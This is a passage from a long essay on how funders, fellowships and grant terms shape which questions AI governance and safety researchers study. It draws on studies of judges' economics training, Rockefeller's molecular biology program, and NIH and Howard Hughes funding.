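Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined this circulation in a 2024 paper on what they call the "AI safety epistemic community," a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that it grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. According to Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy that hosted a talk on the research, they analyzed four activities: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

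On their account, these activities reinforce one another. The welfare student might read a forecast, take career advice based on it, enter a prize competition on the problem it describes, and post his entry on a forum where the forecasters comment. He would find the same priorities in each of these seemingly separate places.

This kind of analysis is good at showing how ideas spread, but it can't measure how many people they changed. Ahmed and colleagues don't compare newcomers before and after they met the community, and they don't examine other communities in the same depth. A similar analysis of academic economics, or of the researchers who study AI's present harms, might find forums, advisers and prizes that work similarly. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* links the culture Ahmed and colleagues describe to much of today's research and policymaking. That larger claim would need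 evidence about what researchers and officials would otherwise have done.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how technical AI safety researchers built a system outside universities in which newcomers can train, find funding and publish. They did so because peer review was slow and universities couldn't afford enough computing power. Applications to MATS, a training program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

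Many trainees took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote that so many students wanted advisers in the subject that some professors who had worked on language took it up as well.

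Training can change what established researchers study, including those who never applied to the funder. Professors who supervise work on a popular subject get more students, and the next group of trainees then finds more professors who can supervise it.

But Transformer's evidence consists mainly of interviews and examples, and many students may have chosen interpretability because it's interesting and doesn't require a huge budget. A subject's popularity can also fade, and Google DeepMind was cutting back some of its interpretability work when the article appeared. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the funder's circle somewhat more credible.

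Insularity also affects admissions, sometimes for innocent reasons. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone already known was much easier than vetting a stranger. Constellation's preference for references from its own network probably saves time in the same way. The welfare student's best reference would come from the political scientist, whom nobody at Constellation knows.

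### Can a short course change an expert's mind?

The best evidence comes from American courts. In 1976 the law professor Henry Manne began teaching economics to federal judges in an intensive course, usually two weeks long, with money from corporations and foundations. By 1999 almost half of all federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu tested whether the course had changed judges' decisions.

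Ash, Chen and Naidu used all the published opinions of the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts. They mainly compared how a judge's decisions changed after the course with how other judges' decisions changed over the same years. This removes the effect of any fixed trait, such as a lifelong dislike of regulation. The comparison would still mislead if judges signed up just as their views were changing. But judges of all backgrounds attended, the course often had more applicants than places, and Manne admitted applicants in the order they applied. The results also held after adjusting for characteristics that predicted when a judge would attend.

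After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, and favored looser antitrust enforcement. They also gave longer prison sentences. In an early draft of the study, judges who had taken the course gave sentences about 20 percent longer than judges who hadn't, once a 2005 Supreme Court ruling had given judges more freedom in sentencing. This comparison between judges is weaker evidence than comparing each judge's decisions before and after the course.

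Federal judges are a useful case because they hold their jobs for life. Nobody at the course could renew a judge's contract or recommend a judge to an employer, so the teaching or the company of the other judges probably caused the change. Fellows in AI governance get a stipend, contacts and the hope of a job along with the teaching, which should make them easier to influence. They are also younger than most judges and have fewer settled opinions.

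Two differences limit how far the result applies to AI governance. First, judges don't choose their cases, so the study measured how they answered questions rather than which ones they asked. The change in their language is the closest evidence on problem choice, since a judge who writes about incentives and costs has noticed different features of a case. Second, the course taught an established discipline and took two weeks of a judge's full attention, while a BlueDot course takes 25 hours, often in the evenings after work. The study also doesn't show whether the judges' decisions got better, and some judges may have learned something true that they should already have known.

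*The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes how the John M. Olin Foundation, one of Manne's supporters, decided what to teach. The foundation wanted American law to become friendlier to free markets, but its director, James Piereson, expected law school deans to reject money for conservative constitutional law. Deans were much more willing to accept money for law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyze legal rules. Piereson told Teles that the approach looked neutral but leaned toward markets and limited government.

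The foundation went on to fund law and economics at leading law schools, including workshops and fellowships. It supported a way of asking questions that would, on average, lead in the direction it wanted, so it didn't need to tell scholars what to conclude. Some of them reached liberal conclusions. A scholar who asks whether a rule is efficient will write a different paper from one who asks whether it's fair, even if neither cares about the foundation's politics.

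Olin's money only partly explains the spread of law and economics. Scholars at the University of Chicago had been developing the method long before Olin funded it, and it would probably have spread to some extent without a foundation, since it gave lawyers new answers to old problems. Coefficient Giving is much more open about its purpose than Olin was. A newcomer who reads its website will learn that it cares most about catastrophic risks, while a law student in an Olin workshop might never have heard what Piereson hoped for. But the newcomer still won't learn from this which questions a course has left out.

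### Every field needs an introduction

People who run these programs can reasonably say that every course leaves things out. An introduction to economics starts with supply and demand, and nobody accuses its teachers of hiding the history of guilds when they leave it out. A newcomer to AI governance needs to know how developers train models, who regulates them and what could go wrong. If advanced AI really might cause a catastrophe, a good course would not spend equal time on every complaint about AI.

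University courses on AI have their own emphases. A 2026 reading list from the University of British Columbia includes a keynote on critical studies of AI in education and a talk on the parallels between AI and religion. The list would give a newcomer a very different idea of which questions matter, and it is no more neutral than BlueDot's. The important difference is that students at a large university have other teachers, who don't depend on the same donor. If a BlueDot student finds that the next fellowship, the mentor and the likely employer all share the course's emphasis, the course has more influence than its 25 hours would suggest.

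Programs also point out that they include critics. GovAI hosts people with a range of interests, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* promises intellectual diversity and bipartisanship. This helps guard against teaching people a single answer, but it does less to widen the range of questions, because Republicans and Democrats can disagree about policy while agreeing that the subject should be advanced AI. Similarly, Manne's lecturers included both Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who was not a free-market conservative, but judges who heard both still spent two weeks studying economics.

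A course can also include critics but leave out the questions they study. A typical session might assign an article arguing that fears of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI does now, followed by a reply. Students would then discuss whether the critic is right about catastrophe, but they wouldn't learn how a welfare office chooses its software, how a claimant can appeal, or what anyone has tried to do to fix the problem.

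### How to check a syllabus

To check a syllabus fairly, reviewers should list questions from outside the program before they read it, because nobody can spot a missing question by reading only what is there. They could collect these questions from legislators' hearings, surveys of the public, and researchers with different funders. For each question, they then decide whether students have to study it, meet it only as an objection to something else, or don't meet it at all.

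| Question | Assigned | Only an objection | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do errors in welfare software harm claimants? | Students read a study of the errors and compare remedies | An article says these errors matter more than future catastrophes, and a reply disagrees | Nothing on the subject |
| Could an advanced model help someone make a biological weapon? | Students read the evidence and assess safeguards | An article dismisses the danger as hype on the way to another topic | Nothing on the subject |

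The second row is there because the same test should also apply to a course that treats catastrophic risks as science fiction. Testing only one funder's programs would reveal only that funder's omissions.

Hours of required work are a better measure of a topic's weight in a course than the number of readings. A syllabus can list forty optional articles on discrimination, and a student with five hours a week may read none of them. It also helps to have two people sort the readings separately, without knowing who funds the course, and to compare syllabuses from several years. If questions about present uses of AI disappear soon after a new grant, the funder may have had some influence, though the teachers may have been reacting to a new generation of models. Asking the teachers why they made the change, and checking their answers against the dates, might separate the two explanations.

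A course's definition of its field can hide what the course leaves out. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple idea that AI safety includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that this conflicts with how people in the field often talk, because many define their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the simple definition, a safety course that omits welfare software has a gap, but if its first week defines safety as preventing catastrophe, the missing topic seems to belong to another field.

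Assignments deserve as much attention as readings because students first practice choosing a problem there. In an AI governance class at Stanford University, law students must write a research paper of at least 25 pages on any topic within the class's subject. A course that leaves the choice open can still narrow it through the examples it praises. If all the past projects on a course's website are about testing advanced models, the welfare student will probably conclude that he should write about testing too.

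## Grantmakers as advisers, strategists and board members

Established researchers also pick up hints about what to study, including from the people who decide whether to fund them. The foundation's grantmaker asked the political scientist whether her work on cities would apply to a national government. It was a good question, and a colleague might have asked it too. Telling a colleague that national governments didn't interest her would not have affected her chances of having a job the next year, but she couldn't be sure the same was true of telling the grantmaker.

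### Advice from someone who controls the money

Open Philanthropy's staff knew about this problem. *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* (Levine 2018) describes staff telling a grantee that some activity seemed worthwhile, meaning only to offer a thought. The grantee would sometimes respond with a major proposal for that activity, or change its plans to do more of it, even if it had good reasons to think the activity was a bad idea. Open Philanthropy therefore encouraged program officers to say when a remark was off the cuff and that they would defer to the grantee's judgment.

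Such a disclaimer may not be enough. Suppose following a suggestion would cost a think tank $50,000 in staff time that it would rather spend on something else, and losing its next grant would cost it $1 million. On money alone, the director should follow the suggestion if ignoring it carries more than a 5 percent chance of losing the grant. If another funder would replace $800,000 of the grant, the net loss falls to $200,000 and the threshold rises to 25 percent. A grantmaker at a dominant funder who sincerely means "feel free to ignore this" therefore has to convince the director that the risk is below 5 percent. A colleague who makes the same suggestion has no grant to withhold, so the director can judge the idea on its merits.

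The grantmaker also rarely finds out that a suggestion was bad. Levine wrote that by default the staff didn't get much pushback, and that they worried about making mistakes that others could see but wouldn't mention. They asked grantees what they would say about Open Philanthropy while complaining at the water cooler, sought out habitually blunt people, and ran surveys that allowed anonymous answers. Without such efforts, a grantmaker who makes a poor suggestion to ten organizations might receive six proposals that adopt it and conclude that it was a good one.

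Levine doesn't give figures for how often any of this happened, but surveys of other funders' grantees include some. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Key Findings and Recommendations* (2022) covers the Eddie and Jules Trump Family Foundation, which supports mathematics and science teaching in Israeli schools. The 52 grantees who responded reported unusually high pressure to change their priorities to get its money, and the pressure had grown over the years. Yet more than 90 percent of the grantees and other partners surveyed agreed with the foundation's goal, and the grantees' ratings put its selection process in the top 10 percent of funders for helpfulness.

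The pressure varies between funders. According to the Ford Foundation's *Closing the feedback loop*, its grantees reported historically low pressure to modify their priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Highly Rated Program Officers Earn Grantees’ Approval* (2017) lists reluctance to press nonprofits to change their proposals among the qualities of the best-regarded grantmakers. So how staff behave seems to matter, as well as who has the money. But surveys like these probably miss people like the political scientist, who liked the grantmaker's idea and would report no pressure.

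### One proposal, from the first form to renewal

Suppose she had applied through the open call on AI governance. Her question could have changed at several points without anyone giving her an instruction:

1. She describes her idea on a short form. Coefficient Giving seldom comments on these forms, so if it invites her to continue, she has to guess whether it liked the cities or the national governments.
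2. In the full proposal she lists the questions she will answer and some nearby ones that she'll leave out. If she has guessed "national governments," the cities go on the second list.
3. She is then able to "clarify and evolve the proposal in dialogue with the grant investigator," and they settle a budget.
4. The investigator asks what she would do with grants of different sizes. A bigger budget needs a bigger project, and she finds the national question easier to enlarge.
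5. Senior staff read the investigator's write-up and may want a narrower focus. The investigator takes this back to her before submitting the proposal again. She can refuse, but she doesn't have the grant yet.
6. About every six months the investigator asks about her progress and about any questions left open at approval. If one of them was whether national officials would use her results, she has a reason to spend more time with national officials. Open Philanthropy once wrote that what its staff learned in these check-ins played "a central part" in their thinking about a grant.
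7. As the money runs out, the investigator reviews what she has done and considers another grant. She will naturally propose more of whatever went well.

Senior staff at Coefficient Giving prompt substantial revisions only occasionally, so most changes to a proposal probably happen earlier, in conversation with the investigator. Many of these changes may improve the work. An investigator who has read fifty proposals can tell when an applicant is promising too much, and a focused study of national procurement may well be better than a vague, broad one. But someone who reads only the final proposal can't tell whether the investigator improved the design or changed the question.

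### Lists, new organizations and board seats

Grantmakers also influence research outside any single application. As informal advisers, they may encourage a grantee to think bigger. Coefficient Giving is proud of cases in which its grantmakers did this, such as Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programs on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving doesn't say who first thought of the economics programs, and Epoch's staff may have wanted them for years.

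A funder that publishes its strategy can reach people its staff have never met. In an account of its early AI governance grants, Open Philanthropy listed existing work that seemed helpful, including some by people it had never funded, and said it hoped to fund more "along these lines." A list of missing projects goes further by naming work that nobody is doing yet. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (2025) asked for policy advice in neglected countries, better reporting of AI incidents, and technology for verifying international treaties, among other things. Anyone can dispute a published list, unlike a hint given in a private call.

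Muehlhauser's post also describes how grantmakers create organizations. In "active grantmaking," they work out what project would fill a gap, search for a founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The founder can reshape the project to suit their own strengths and strategic views. Muehlhauser wrote that the funder had done this several times, but didn't name the organizations. The clearest case in AI governance is probably Horizon, which, according to Politico, Open Philanthropy had effectively created. The practice is common in other fields too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Funder-Initiated Startups* that it was surprising how often a funder had taken a leading role in creating a major nonprofit.

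Board members have formal power, and the best public record of a grantmaker on a board concerns OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

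This shows who proposed the arrangement and what the funder hoped to change, but not what changed. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked with Karnofsky wrote that it's hard to establish what difference a board member makes, but that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. That account is plausible, though secondhand. OpenAI also had large sources of money besides Open Philanthropy, so it could ignore Karnofsky's advice more easily than a small think tank could. Open Philanthropy may also have picked up ideas from OpenAI, since two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

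There is less evidence for AI governance institutes. When GovAI became an independent nonprofit, it thanked Open Philanthropy for financial support, and its advisory board included Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy employee. According to Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra*, she also sat on the board of Redwood, a technical lab, while leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI research. By late 2026, GovAI's *Team* listed four directors and identified none of them as Coefficient Giving staff. One of them, Helen Toner, was interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had also funded.

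These records show who held a seat, but whether Cotra's seat changed GovAI's research questions is unknown. There also seems to be no public example of a Coefficient Giving grantmaker attending an AI governance institute's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

### The 2026 move toward finding gaps

On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its open AI governance call and moved staff time toward "proactively identifying and addressing gaps." It expected to issue more calls but hadn't decided when. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the staff now expected transformative AI sooner, and many important gaps had drawn no good applications. They would have preferred to do both but didn't have enough people. In a reply to comments, the post's author expected most of the staff time added by new hires on one team to go into strategy and active grantmaking.

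Under the open call, applicants drafted the questions and grantmakers suggested changes, but active grantmaking reverses these roles. This matters because later drafts usually resemble the first. A founder who is given a project on verifying treaties might improve it, but is unlikely to turn it into a study of how cities buy software. The funder will also see fewer questions that its own staff would not have thought of.

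In some cases, applicants can still propose a project before the funder does. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, invites founders to propose ambitious AI safety initiatives. It also uses talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for successful referrals. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders with a better idea than the ones on its list should pitch it, but the funder automatically filters out proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. The smallest grants described are $200,000, and the program is for people who will start an organization or perhaps a new team. The political scientist who wants to write three papers would need to seek funding elsewhere, for example from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which still mostly responds to applications.

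Good arguments support the change. Some useful work won't attract applicants however long a call stays open, because it doesn't fit anyone's current job. The people grantmakers recruit may also be harder to influence than those who apply. An engineer with a well-paid post at an AI company can refuse the money or insist on a different project, whereas a researcher whose contract is about to end has much less choice. And if the Swedish study is right that writing an application moves people toward a call's subjects, closing a call removes one kind of influence.

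Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, supports more proactive grantmaking but warns against a "strategic funder" who claims to have all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors." Berger contrasts this with the organization's older practice of funding any opportunity that met its bar for cost-effectiveness, which left more room for grantees' own knowledge. In a field with a dominant funder, there may be nobody else to pay for a project that doesn't fit that funder's plan.

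### Warren Weaver and the rise of molecular biology

Funders had tried something similar long before AI. The mathematician Warren Weaver headed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division. According to *A report on scientific branch creation*, the foundation put "quantitative biology" ahead of every other science from 1933. Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938, fifteen years before Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly."

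Historians disagree about how much difference Weaver's program made. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* notes that Robert Kohler and Pnina Abir-Am both argue that Weaver was dedicated to research that crossed disciplines. Kohler studied the program as a case of managing science, in which a foundation officer worked out a policy and found scientists to carry it out. Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, puts more weight on cooperation, arguing that leading scientists and their sponsors together directed biology toward a shared vision of science and society. If Kay is right, it may be impossible to say whether Weaver or the scientists chose the questions.

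Abir-Am is more critical of the program and gives it less credit. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, reports that Abir-Am called the program a "colonization" of biology by physics, meant to produce quick progress. Abir-Am accepts that the foundation sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but denies that it directly created the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. García Deister adds that the foundation was one of the most stable sources of funding during the transition, but that this alone doesn't make it important to the outcome.

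Part of the dispute is about what needs explaining. Weaver could have changed what many biologists did in the 1930s without being responsible for a discipline that took shape thirty years later. In the mid-1940s, scientists who moved into molecular biology from physics or biochemistry still considered it a gamble. This may mean that the foundation's money had done little to make the field secure, or that hardly anyone would have taken the gamble without it. Nor does the field's success show that Weaver chose well, because nobody knows what the sciences that lost Rockefeller money would have discovered with it.

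Some government agencies now give program staff a role similar to Weaver's. At ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, program directors design research programs and manage the projects closely. The larger shift that Popp and colleagues found among ARPA-E's grantees may be due to this active management, or simply to the agency's recruiting of scientists from other fields, who have further to move. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar projects whose directors intervene often with ones whose directors rarely do.

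### What grantmakers know, and why grantees ask them

Grantmakers can reply that they see things a single researcher can't. In *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2015) argued that a funder may be well placed to notice a missing organization, because it knows everyone working on a problem and can pay for someone new. A grantmaker might know that two other people are already studying how cities buy software, and save the political scientist two years. Grantmakers also see private information about which past projects worked.

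That is a strong reason to listen to grantmakers about gaps and duplication, but a weaker reason to defer to them about which questions matter, since a funder knows most about the part of a field that it funds or considers funding. Karnofsky similarly thought that a funder could help with a weakness it had spotted, but should defer to a well-informed grantee when the two simply disagreed. He suspected that many organizations wanted money badly enough to act against their own interests when an opinionated funder pushed them.

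Grantmakers can also truthfully say that grantees ask for their advice. People asked Open Philanthropy's staff to brainstorm with them and sit on their boards, insisting that they only wanted ideas, but Levine reports that these requests often turned out to be about fundraising. The staff joked that too many people had heard the saying "If you want money, ask for advice." A request for advice is therefore poor evidence that a researcher wanted to reconsider her question.

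Grantees sometimes welcome a funder's advice, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, exists because of one such case. Karnofsky recalled that GiveWell didn't have the idea for what became Open Philanthropy until Good Ventures showed strong interest in its work. Good Ventures, a major funder, encouraged GiveWell's staff to think about how they would spend much larger sums, and they thought harder about it than they otherwise would have. This changed what they worked on, apparently without an instruction, and they seem to have been glad of it.

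### Which records would settle a case

To find out whether a grantmaker changed a particular question, one would need to know who raised it first and what the researcher had planned beforehand. Most of this evidence is in private files. Published grant pages rarely give this much detail, though the OpenAI page records who approached whom.

| Record | Points toward the funder's influence | Points away from it |
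|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the proposal | The new question appears after the first call | It was already there before any contact |
| Emails and notes of calls | The grantmaker raised it | The researcher raised it and asked for an opinion |
| The investigator's write-up | Approval depended on dropping the old question | The investigator was willing to fund either |
| Board minutes | The funder's representative proposed the topic, and the staff had planned something else | The staff proposed it, and the representative took no part |

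The drafts can mislead if the researcher guessed what the funder wanted. The political scientist might have read the call, written "national governments" on her first form and never mentioned cities to anyone at the foundation. The files would then make it look as if the question had been hers from the start. A reader would need her notes from before she read the call, or the application she sent to a different funder that spring, to see that it wasn't.

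## Short grants and uncertain renewal: why they favor safe and familiar topics

Suppose the political scientist's grant lasts 24 months. She needs some warning if her job is about to end, so the foundation decides in month 18 whether to renew. Writing up and publishing a study takes her about six months. To have something to show the foundation, she must therefore finish the research by month 12, halfway through the grant.

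A researcher has two ideas for a study of national procurement. She could compare the published purchasing rules of ten countries, which she can do from her desk. Or she could follow three ministries as they buy an AI system and start using it, which would show whether ministries follow the rules. The ministry study would probably teach her more, but the ministries might take eight months to let her in, and one might put off the purchase for a year. The grantmaker may well find the ministry study more interesting too. The researcher may still choose the desk study, because she can be fairly sure of finishing it by month 12 of her grant.

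### How a deadline changes the odds

If a grant lasts T months, the funder decides on renewal d months before it ends, and writing up takes w months, then T − d − w months remain for research that can affect the decision. In her case that is 24 − 6 − 6 = 12 months. A three-year grant would leave 24 months, so a grant 50% longer would double her research time. A one-year grant would leave none, and the foundation would have to judge her on older work or early impressions.

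These figures vary a lot. Some policy researchers can write a useful memo in two weeks, and a grantmaker who reads drafts may give credit for an unfinished study that is going well. In American biomedicine, researchers must think about renewal even earlier. NIH's main grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years and can support a whole laboratory. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) reports that scientists typically apply to renew it one to two years before the money runs out.

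To see how much the deadline could matter, suppose the foundation renews 85 percent of grants that have produced a visible result and 35 percent of those that haven't. (All these figures are invented.) The desk study has a 90 percent chance of producing a result in time, and the ministry study has a 30 percent chance. Her chances of renewal are then:

- **Desk study:** 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80
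- **Ministry study:** 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.50

Choosing the ministry study would lower her chance of renewal by 30 percentage points. If a longer grant raised the study's chance of producing a result in time to 60 percent, her chance of renewal would rise to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.65, which halves the gap. The foundation could also narrow the gap without lengthening the grant, by renewing more of the grants that produced no result in time. If it renewed 65 percent of them, she would have a 71 percent chance of renewal with the ministry study and 83 percent with the desk study.

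| Study and terms | Result in time | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Desk study, two-year grant | 90% | 80% |
| Ministry study, two-year grant | 30% | 50% |
| Ministry study, longer grant | 60% | 65% |
| Ministry study, two-year grant, forgiving review | 30% | 71% |

The gap matters more to her if she is unlikely to find other funding when the foundation says no. If she had an even chance of replacing the grant elsewhere, her risk of ending up with no money would be 10 percent with the desk study and 25 percent with the ministry study. If the foundation is a dominant funder, the risks stay close to 20 and 50 percent.

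Selection alone can also shift the field toward quick studies. If half of the researchers always chose quick studies and had an 80 percent chance of each renewal, while the other half always chose slow ones and had a 50 percent chance, 51 percent of the first group and about 13 percent of the second would still have their grants after three renewal decisions. Researchers who do quick studies would then make up four in five of those still funded.

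A deadline favors familiar subjects for a similar reason. If the political scientist chooses a new subject, she could spend most of the first year looking for data and for officials willing to talk, while on a familiar one she may have half of the results before the grant begins. Some questions also take a long time to answer, whoever studies them. A law's effects can take years to appear, so researchers on two-year grants will probably write more proposals for new laws than studies of how the old ones worked.

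### Do reviewers penalize risk?

All this assumes that funders are reluctant to renew grants for risky work, and NIH seems to be. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined renewal decisions for more than 100,000 R01 grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant led to extreme outcomes, whether its results disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from previous subjects, and whether the work stood out from what others in the field were doing. By every measure, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the difference was larger for new investigators.

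The last two measures come close to what "familiar" means here. A scientist who stayed with an old subject, or with the field's usual ones, had a better chance of renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for many differences between scientists, institutions and grants, but the riskier grants may still have been weaker in ways their data didn't capture. Their result also concerns how reviewers treat risky work, and scientists might pursue that work anyway.

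In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. The third was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, and they thought it had almost no chance of working. They funded the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his NIH funding would end if he didn't have strong results by the time of renewal. He got them within four years, and the next set of reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for this work. People tell this story because it ended well, and we don't know how many scientists took a similar risk and lost their laboratories.

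Some scientists say they now avoid such bets. For *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, Meirmans (2024) held group sessions with 57 Dutch and Swiss researchers. In every group whose comments Meirmans analyzed, participants discussed whether competitive funding discourages new and risky work, and most thought it does. Several blamed the weight funders put on a researcher's record, which one said encourages people to stay in areas where they have proven themselves. But these complaints are about competition for grants in general, and they don't show how much difference a longer grant would make.

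### The Howard Hughes investigators

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso provide the best-known evidence on longer and more forgiving funding. They studied biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, had appointed as "investigators." Most appointments lasted five years, and the institute usually renewed them at least once. It funded people rather than projects, so an investigator could drop a failing idea without asking anyone. At renewal, reviewers looked only at five papers the investigator had chosen and a short plan for the next five years. Investigators who lost their appointments got two more years of money while they looked for other support.

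Investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that the first review was lenient, and the records are consistent with this. The institute ended about 16 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists who had published more, or had written more highly cited papers, were more likely to pass the second review but not the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mostly on NIH funding. They excluded people with no good match in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, and compared how much each group's output had changed. Appointment was associated with 39 percent more papers, and with nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1 percent in their field.

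The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that drew fewer citations, adjusted for the papers' age, than anything they had written before. Their papers used newer keywords and repeated fewer from their own earlier work. Both results are what one would expect if they were trying more new things.

For about three years after the appointments, the two groups published at similar rates. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder that reviewed them at 18 months would have seen no benefit.

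It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the time the investigators had. The institute picks unusual people. Even before their appointments, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the most cited 1 percent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for this, and argue that the extra failures are evidence against the idea that the institute simply picked stars. But they concede that its judges may have spotted scientists who were about to try something new. The investigators also had large budgets, freedom to change projects, and detailed advice from leading scientists. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers.

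Nintil, a blog that has examined the study closely, doubts that any statistical adjustment could make the groups comparable. By the end of the period, the most successful prize winner had 38 papers in the top 1 percent, while the most successful investigator had 144. Nintil also questions the claim that a typical R01 lasts only three years, since fewer than a tenth are now that short. If most of the prize winners had grants of four or five years, the length of the appointments can't explain much, and the lenient first review, the two-year cushion and the freedom to change projects are likelier explanations. In the invented example, too, a forgiving review helped the ministry study more than a longer grant did.

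Research on tenure, which gives professors a permanent job, offers some support for the idea that security matters. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that professors tend to do more novel work after tenure, but with fewer successes. There is no sharp break at tenure, so part of the change may come from age and experience.

### What professors would do with a longer grant

On average, professors who imagine a longer grant don't plan to take more risks. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered 4,175 American professors a hypothetical grant that they could spend on any research. They randomly varied its size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from five options: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger ongoing projects, or greater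 accuracy.

The computer assigned the grants at random, so differences in the answers can't come from a funder's choice of people. That choice is the main problem with the Howard Hughes study. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but increased interest in riskier projects only among those with tenure. When a grant was nearly three times as long, its effect on the share choosing riskier projects was about 10 percentage points greater for tenured professors than for the others. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure already face a deadline, the tenure decision, which a longer grant doesn't postpone.

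When professors imagined receiving larger grants, they became more interested in expanding ongoing projects and less interested in pursuing new directions. Drug companies seem to do the opposite when they receive a windfall. Myers and Tham think new directions may require scarce resources, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, which makes it easier to spend a large sum on work already under way. If think tanks behave like these professors, a funder that doubles a grant may mostly get more of the same research.

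The professors didn't seem to find the length of grants a serious constraint. In a second experiment, they were willing to give up only about $50,000 to have a grant for another year. They valued a percentage increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as the same percentage increase in its length. Myers and Tham estimate that realistic changes to grants would shift professors' choices of strategy by only one or two percentage points. They conclude that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than what the winners do.

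This seriously challenges the argument about deadlines, though it may not apply to AI governance. The professors earned about $157,000 on average, only $25,000 of it from grants or other temporary money, and 59 percent had tenure. A think tank researcher whose whole salary comes from one grant faces a deadline when the grant ends, and a longer grant would postpone it. She might respond more to a longer grant than an untenured professor would, or less if she expected to need several quick publications to get her next job. The answers are also hypothetical, and only about 3 percent of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey.

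### When the money arrives late

Uncertain renewal can damage a research group even if the funder eventually renews the grant. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied R01 grants that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. More than 20 percent of them had a gap of over 30 days between the old funding and the new.

Tham found that when funding arrived late, laboratories with a single R01 spent 52 percent less over 16 months than similar laboratories whose money arrived on time, and 96 percent less in the worst month. The cuts began about three months before the old grant ended. Laboratories with several R01s kept their spending steady. The effect on publications was too uncertain to measure.

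Tax records show that in laboratories with one R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent. The rise was 6 points for graduate students and postdocs, while faculty were unaffected. About half of the people who lost or left American jobs because of the gaps appear to have left the country, and most of them published less or not at all. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, perhaps because staff leave as soon as they become unsure of their pay. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the grant came through.

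NIH doesn't delay grants at random and may have delayed the weaker ones. But that would probably have hurt laboratories with several grants too, and Tham and colleagues found no effect on staff at those laboratories.

The second grant that protected these laboratories often came from NIH as well. Two grants from one funder can therefore protect a group from a late payment, but they won't help if the funder stops funding the subject. A think tank with three grants from Coefficient Giving is in roughly this position.

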